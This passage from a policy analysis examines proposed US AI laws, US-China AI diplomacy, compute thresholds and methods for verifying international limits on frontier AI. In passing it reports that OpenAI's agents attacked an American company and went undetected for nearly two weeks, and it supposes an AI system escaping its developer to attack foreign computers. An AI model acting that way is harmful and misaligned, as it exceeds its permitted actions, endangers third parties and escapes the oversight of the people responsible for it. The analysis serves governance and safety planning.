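| Named sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer, Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |

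The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a real limit. It would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop a model. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A foreign government could check a bound on inputs such as computing power more easily than one on capability growth, because data centres are hard to hide and no outsider can yet reliably measure how fast a company's unreleased models are improving.

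Most of the act's duties would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. But the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, so the delay matters less for stopping a plainly dangerous model than for the gradual controls on growth.

Beyer called the outline "a roadmap towards a safer AI future for the country and the world". The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes duties for "frontier labs" without explaining whether foreign labs would have the same duties when they sell to Americans. It also doesn't mention trade or agreements with other governments. Requiring approval before release, as Schiff's bill does, would be the most natural way to apply American rules to foreign models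 because, like a port inspection, it would check them before they reach American customers. Its effect would depend on whether foreign developers want those customers enough to submit to it.

### Two bills from Senator Sanders

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has proposed a data centre moratorium bill, S. 4214, that would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. This restriction is a trade clause that also relies on supplier leverage, since American companies design most of the chips.

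China has little of this trade left to lose, unlike the countries that the Montreal Protocol's clause drew in. The chip controls already deny it Nvidia's best chips, so the bill could cut off only the weaker chips that officials still allow and any other hardware it covers. American allies and the Gulf states that are building large data centres have much more to lose, so the clause would put the most pressure on countries that are less of a worry.

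How well the offer would work also depends on what counts as a comparable law. A country that had to pass a moratorium on new data centres to qualify would have less use for the hardware that the law entitled it to buy. Requiring safety rules instead would make the offer more attractive, but American officials would have to judge dozens of foreign laws, and governments would suspect them of favouring friendly countries.

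In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

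The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". This is the clearest international aim in any of the bills. But the president conducts negotiations, and presidents of both parties have treated instructions from Congress about diplomacy as advice. The sponsors' summary sets no deadline for seeking agreements, and the American ban would apply even if none were reached.

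In that respect the bill resembles Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. But Nixon gave up weapons his advisers thought nearly useless, and few people in Washington or Beijing think that of advanced AI. A ban that required a major sacrifice from the United States might convince China that the Americans were sincere, but it might equally tempt China to catch up while the United States waited.

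The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would make the ban hard for other countries to copy. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models arguably meet that definition now, so a foreign government considering the same ban would need to know whether it was forbidding a future danger or products its citizens already use.

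### The Congress that meets in January

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will then control both chambers. That helps the three newest bills, which all have Democratic sponsors, and makes Congress less likely to override state laws.

Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override him. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Republican support therefore still matters, and the revised FRONTIER Act has less of it than the original did. Trahan says she is still talking with Obernolte, but he has not signed on to the new version. She removed the uniform national standard, which was one of the features that had appealed to the original bill's Republican sponsors. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, and she also wants states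 to be free to set their own safeguards.

A veto is not certain, because the administration has already moved from voluntary reviews towards approval before release, and a law requiring such approval would give its practice a firmer legal basis. A testing law with emergency powers looks more likely than the full Sanders ban. In November Casar himself called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

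### A dialogue and an incident channel

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for incidents. Their officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 without announcing any agreement, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither a dialogue nor a channel limits what anyone may build. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A channel can still prevent a disaster. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might think the American government had attacked deliberately, and a quick, believable explanation could stop Beijing from retaliating.

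The government cannot explain an incident to Beijing until it learns what happened. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Even if the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the company would have had three more days to report it. The July bill also restricts incident reports to people who specifically need them and makes no provision for sharing them with another country, so officials would have to work out what they could tell Beijing during the incident.

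Each side might also disbelieve the other's account of an incident. Moscow gave a false account of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, and an AI developer's records are easier to hide than graves. A government that had caused an incident on purpose would claim it was an accident, just as a government that had caused one by accident would.

The September agreement provided for an exchange in November, and it is unclear what came of it. In October, Trump spoke against working with China on AI safety. Officials can keep a channel open without their president's enthusiasm, and an incident that frightened both governments might change his mind. But a limit on frontier models would require far more from him. He would have to restrain American companies while relying on a Chinese promise, and Chinese officials would have to believe that he intended to keep restraining them.

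## What an American AI framework would need for other countries to follow

The older rules spread when refusing them hurt other countries more than accepting them. Rules that required a state to give up something valuable worked only if outsiders could detect violations. The United States can probably make refusing its AI rules worse for its allies than accepting them. But it has already used most of its obvious leverage over China, and the methods for detecting violations are incomplete.

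### What the United States can withhold, and what it can offer

Access to American customers matters a great deal to a developer that sells subscriptions, but much less to the leading Chinese developers, which publish their weights. China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, claimed in September 2026 that global downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion. A download earns its developer nothing directly, so an American import rule would cost these companies little.

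An import rule would cost American users more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the best closed model on a common index, at 60 percent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) also reports that Chinese models have become more popular with American companies. Those companies would have reason to oppose an import rule. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

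Chips and cloud services give the United States more leverage, though mainly over friendly countries. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Epoch AI assigned another 1.12 million, about one in eighteen of the total, to China, although Chinese companies may own or rent some of the others.

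| What the United States controls | Worth to allies and the Gulf states | Worth to China |
|---|---|---|
| American customers | High for developers that sell access | Low for developers that publish weights |
| American frontier models | High | Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access there |
| Cloud services | High; moving to another provider is slow | Already restricted, so valuable mainly as an offer |
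| Advanced chips | High; no supplier outside the American controls sells an equal | Mostly denied, so valuable mainly as an offer |

In the tipping model from the ozone treaty, a country joins when the trade it would lose by staying out exceeds its net cost of joining. Suppose that cost is 8 again. An ally that buys 20 units of chips and cloud services would join once members supplied more than 40 percent of them. Existing controls already keep some chips from China and may have cut its trade at stake to 4. China would then stay out even if every supplier in the world joined, because it would lose only 4 units of trade.

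It could offer them instead. If R is the value of the access that China would get only by complying, the condition becomes

s · T + R > c − b

When s · T is 4, any offer worth more than 4 would be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests something close to this. It argues that if inspectors could check how exported chips were used, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more.

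The United States has to offer China something it cannot get otherwise. Washington already allows some H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, and each chip sold without a safety condition leaves it less to bargain with. The AI OVERWATCH Act would create the opposite problem by barring sales of the best chips, so a president could not offer them. Beijing might also turn the offer down, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and knows that Washington can change its mind.

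China could also comply until the chips arrived and then stop. Renting out computing power is safer than selling chips because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once, but China would probably value it less for the same reason.

The other way to change the result is to raise b, the benefit China sees in limiting its own developers. This requires no chips. A serious accident in China or shared evidence about what a dangerous model can do might raise b.

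### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed using trade restrictions to enforce international AI standards. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that wrote them into law and enforced them. Member countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

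Aviation works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits how well each government oversees its airlines. If a government falls short, the American aviation regulator can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China belongs to this system and recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the international standards.

Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which deals with money laundering. The ban on money laundering is Simmons's example of a rule that other countries gain by refusing. The task force's assessors check whether a country has the law and whether its authorities apply it. The bribery convention was weak on the second point.

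Under the proposal, each government would license three things:

- frontier models that take more than about 10^24 operations to train
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to account for their chips and report customers training frontier models

Chinese officials would inspect Chinese developers, and the international body would inspect the officials' work. This would give foreigners fewer chances to steal an American company's secrets. But Washington would have to trust the body's assessment of Chinese regulators, who answer to the same government that might want to cheat.

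Under the strictest version, a country would have to apply the trade restrictions itself to keep its certificate. Governments are normally reluctant to punish a violator, and each hopes that another will do it. Here, any government that let a violator off would put its own trade at risk. Trager and colleagues admit that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow until the arrangement collapsed.

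The import ban looks like the weakest part of the proposal. AI now helps to write software and design products of every kind, so customs officers could not tell which goods had been made with the help of a forbidden model. The members of the Montreal Protocol abandoned the idea of a similar ban on circuit boards made with CFCs. A rule that covered only access to models and computing power would be much easier to apply. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which may be what rival governments fear most.

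Congress could prepare for such a regime before the organisation exists. An American law could exempt a foreign developer from a second, American audit if its own country enforced comparable rules. Sanders's data centre bill already makes hardware exports depend on comparable laws, but American officials would decide which laws qualify. Other governments would find an independent assessor easier to accept.

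### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's declared work follows the rules and that there is no undeclared work. The IAEA has the same two tasks with nuclear plants. The table combines their assessment with Koopmanschap and Barten's.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible while so few companies make them |
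| Visits to data centres | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Ready, but needs many inspectors |
| Sensors and network taps beside the chips | Whether declared jobs explain all the activity | Needs research and trials |
| Security features inside the chips | What each chip did | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | False declarations and secret sites | Ready, with uncertain results |
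| Satellites | Large undeclared data centres | Works for big sites that nobody has disguised |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers inspections usable now, but notes that visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. The sensors are meant to fill that gap with a calculation like the one for plutonium:

unexplained computing = estimated total − declared jobs

Power meters help inspectors estimate the total. The inspectors then rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.

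Small errors in accounting for computing power matter, as they do with plutonium. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and let auditors check the logs. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. A company with a million H100 chips could then hide the work of 60,000. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that speed, those 60,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

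*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, which is to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. The recordings would provide evidence about declared chips but not about data centres that inspectors do not know exist.

Satellites can find most large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. A classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data centre above that size in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and a determined government might conceal one several times larger.

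Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to complete a training run under the same assumptions about speed.

| Hidden H100 chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellites could therefore help police a limit of 10^26, because a site too small to notice would need most of a year or longer to reach it. They would help little with a limit of 10^24.

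The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit.

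To enforce such a low limit, the treaty would put nearly all advanced chips under supervision. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity data and informants, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access. The United States and China would lead the council in charge, and each could also gather its own intelligence.

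The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limit on computation. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research. But inspectors would have to learn what those people were working on, which is more like verifying a ban on biological weapons, a problem no one has solved, than like counting chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty, and propose reaching it in stages.

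Secrecy would be a problem for any of these schemes. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence, then removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, and it would presumably be even less willing to show such evidence to a Chinese inspector. Baker and colleagues hope that devices vetted by both countries could analyse secret data and report only whether a developer had kept the rules. Nobody has yet shown that such devices can withstand a government that wants to defeat them.

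The United States could practise verifying AI rules abroad by enforcing its chip export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections, remote tours in which an auditor directs the camera, and audits of what cloud companies rent to their customers. Washington already needs these tools against smuggling. If they worked in Malaysia, an agreement with China could adopt them, much as Congress relied on existing IAEA inspections in 1978.

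### The trouble with 10^26

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers to regulate. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less compute than that to train, including some that had advanced the frontier.

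Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying only on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

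*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may still be above the threshold. If so, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's test is whether a company has ever trained such a model. The threshold is more likely to miss an efficient company that has never needed a training run that large, and several Chinese developers have had to be efficient.

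Each year, a fixed computation threshold covers more ordinary models while dangerous ones fall below it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, what takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. Developers also keep using more computation. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

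Lowering the training compute threshold helps the law but makes compliance harder to verify, since smaller training runs fit in buildings that satellites miss. Experts do not agree on a figure even for an outright ban. The four draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

Legislators and companies have suggested other triggers:

| Trigger | Who proposes it | What it might miss | Could another country check it? |
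|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and spending | FRONTIER Act, for its upper tiers | State laboratories and cheap developers | Poorly |
| Growth in capabilities or inputs | SAFE AI Act | Sudden gains from better algorithms, if the limit covers only inputs | Inputs, partly |
| Human-level performance | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Little; it may cover current products | By testing released models |
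| Pretraining loss | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic | Gains from later training | Only with access to the model |
| AI's share of AI research | Anthropic, as a measurement | Work that companies classify differently | Only from inside the company |

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company stop at agreed levels of loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, so it avoids the main defect of a compute threshold. But Kaplan notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

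Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are closer to the danger that worries the sponsors of the newer bills. But a foreign government would have to believe figures that the companies produced themselves.

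The total computing power an organisation controls may be the best starting point for an international rule. Chips are physical objects, and an efficient developer that uses many of them for research cannot escape the rule by keeping each training run small. An American law could use total computing power to decide whom to inspect, then use model tests to decide what to restrict.

### A lead of about three months

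A limit on American developers alone would bind the most capable models only until someone else caught up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a closed model had first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimated, from the length of tasks that models can complete, that open models in general lag by about 4.4 months.

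These figures compare publicly available models. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap to the frontier is larger than the figures show. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

The American double-hull rule took 19 months to become international, about six times as long as Raschka's gap. The nuclear export condition took 14 years. The IMO matched the EU's ban on single-hull tankers in seven weeks, but only by amending an existing treaty.

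Suppose American developers stopped all progress for a year while Chinese developers continued. The table shows progress in months at the present American pace for two cases, one in which Chinese developers keep up that pace and one in which they slow to half of it once they have no new American models to learn from.

| Chinese lag at the start | Chinese pace during the pause | China compared with the paused American level after a year | Delay to the world's best model |
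|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Full | 9 months ahead | 3 months |
| 3 months | Half | 3 months ahead | 9 months |
| 6 months | Full | 6 months ahead | 6 months |
| 6 months | Half | Level | 12 months |

MIRI's estimate is similar, as Scher and colleagues think an American pause would buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

The effect of an American pause depends heavily on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. The United States accuses them of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. If such extraction explains much of their progress, a pause would slow them too. Someone who believes the accusation has less reason to worry that a pause would give China a long lead.

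A pause of a few months would be long enough to test existing models more thoroughly, secure their weights and repair software that the next models might attack, but too short to negotiate a treaty from scratch. It would be far more useful if officials already had a draft treaty and a tested method of inspection when it began.

### What American companies and China say they want

American developers have begun to ask for limits on their competitors, but most of their proposals would leave the developers themselves in control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower development and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Under Pachocki's common limits, each company would make its own commitments.

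DuPont asked for a treaty when it expected American regulators to act whether or not it agreed. AI companies have less reason to expect that, because Trump argues that regulation would help China and Congress has passed no limit. Approval before release may still lead them to seek international rules, because a company that has to wait for Washington's permission will want Chinese companies to wait too, at least where they compete for the same customers.

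Chip companies could also come to support an agreement. Nvidia loses sales under the present export controls and would gain sales if China could buy better chips in return for complying. It would then have a commercial interest in effective inspections, but also in inspectors finding no violations.

Chinese officials describe the problem differently. Xie wants the two countries to install "guardrails and brakes" together, but says that insecurity comes from cutting technological ties, not from openness. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, has also called for more dialogue on AI. When Amodei called for both cooperation and continued chip controls, the foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

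Judging by these statements, China's conditions for accepting a limit would probably include relief from the chip controls and acceptance of its open models. The open models would be the harder issue, because an agreement requiring approval before release would have to cover published weights to be effective. However, a statement to a foreign newspaper is poor evidence of what China would sign. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that both governments appeared to be backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind each other.

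Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible for now. She thought it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. In the tipping model, such an acknowledgement would be a first step towards raising b.

### Whether to act first

The main reason to act first is credibility. Chinese officials who suspect another attempt to hold them back would find it harder to dismiss a limit that had already cost American companies money. Nixon gave up germ weapons before there was a treaty banning them, and Congress required double hulls on oil tankers before the IMO did. Waiting also makes a later agreement harder to check, because chips and knowledge spread in the meantime.

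Opponents can answer that Nixon gave up little and the Soviet Union cheated anyway, and that Congress could enforce its tanker rule in American ports. Neither precedent shows that a rival will copy a major sacrifice when it could gain by refusing.

Others would have the United States act only if China does. Baker and colleagues warn that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage, and Scher and colleagues argue that a halt works only if it covers every country. This position best fits the evidence on valuable weapons, but two governments can wait for each other indefinitely, each citing the other's caution as proof of bad faith.

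The Montreal Protocol took effect only once enough countries had joined. Congress could similarly pass a limit on frontier models now and have it take effect once China adopted a comparable one and inspectors could check compliance with both. The law would restrict no one until China acted, so critics would call it an empty gesture. But it would give negotiators a text, and China would know that Congress had already agreed to its side of the deal.

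The third view is that the United States should not limit its developers at all, because rivals would gain. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made this objection to Sanders's legislation. Trump makes it more simply when he says that the nation that leads in AI "wins". If AI soon does most AI research, even a short lead could grow quickly, and a year's pause might give that lead to an authoritarian government. On the less favourable assumptions in the table above, China would finish the year well ahead.

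Supporters of a limit reply that a lead does not protect a country from its own models. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, and winning the race would not have prevented it. Supporters can also argue that a three-month lead leaves little time to make a dangerous system safe before a rival has one too. Both sides' arguments are sound but incomplete. Which matters more depends on how likely developers are to lose control of their own systems, and the history of tankers and CFCs does not show how likely that is.

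The objection is much stronger against a ban than against other laws, because a company that publishes a safety plan or lets in an auditor gives up little of its lead.

### Disclosure, audits and bans

| | Disclosure law | Audit law | Development ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on a country that copies it | Low | Moderate; it needs capable, independent auditors | Very high if rivals cheat |
| Value if only the United States has it | Most of its value | Most of its value for American models | A delay of some months |
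| What others must check | Published reports | Whether the auditors do their job | Large data centres, hidden sites and perhaps research |
| Likely route abroad | Governments copy it | Governments recognise each other's audits | A treaty that includes China |
| Chance with allies | Good; Europe already has similar duties | Fair | Low without China |
| Chance with China | Fair for incident reports, lower for publication | Low at first, better with Chinese auditors | Low at present |

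A disclosure law could spread the way bank capital rules did, since governments lose little by copying it and customers may prefer developers that comply. Governments would also learn more about what has gone wrong elsewhere, which could change their view of the risks. But a disclosure law does not stop developers from building anything, so its adoption abroad would not show that other countries were ready to limit what developers build.

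An audit law is harder to copy but would do more to prepare for international rules. China will not give an American-licensed auditor continuing access to a Chinese laboratory. It might let a Chinese auditor in and allow an international body to assess that auditor's methods, along the lines Trager and colleagues suggest. For that to work, the American law would need to define a competent audit in terms another country could adopt, and let auditors share some findings abroad. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does neither.

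A ban would need three things that are missing now: a trigger that developers could not avoid by being more efficient, inspections that both the American and Chinese governments trusted, and a reason for China to accept it. Congress could start on the inspections by funding trials of sensors and remote checks in American data centres and inviting foreign experts, including Chinese ones, to look for ways to cheat. Companies would have to protect their secrets during the trials but would not have to stop training models. Congress would also have to let the president promise more than a series of 90-day orders.
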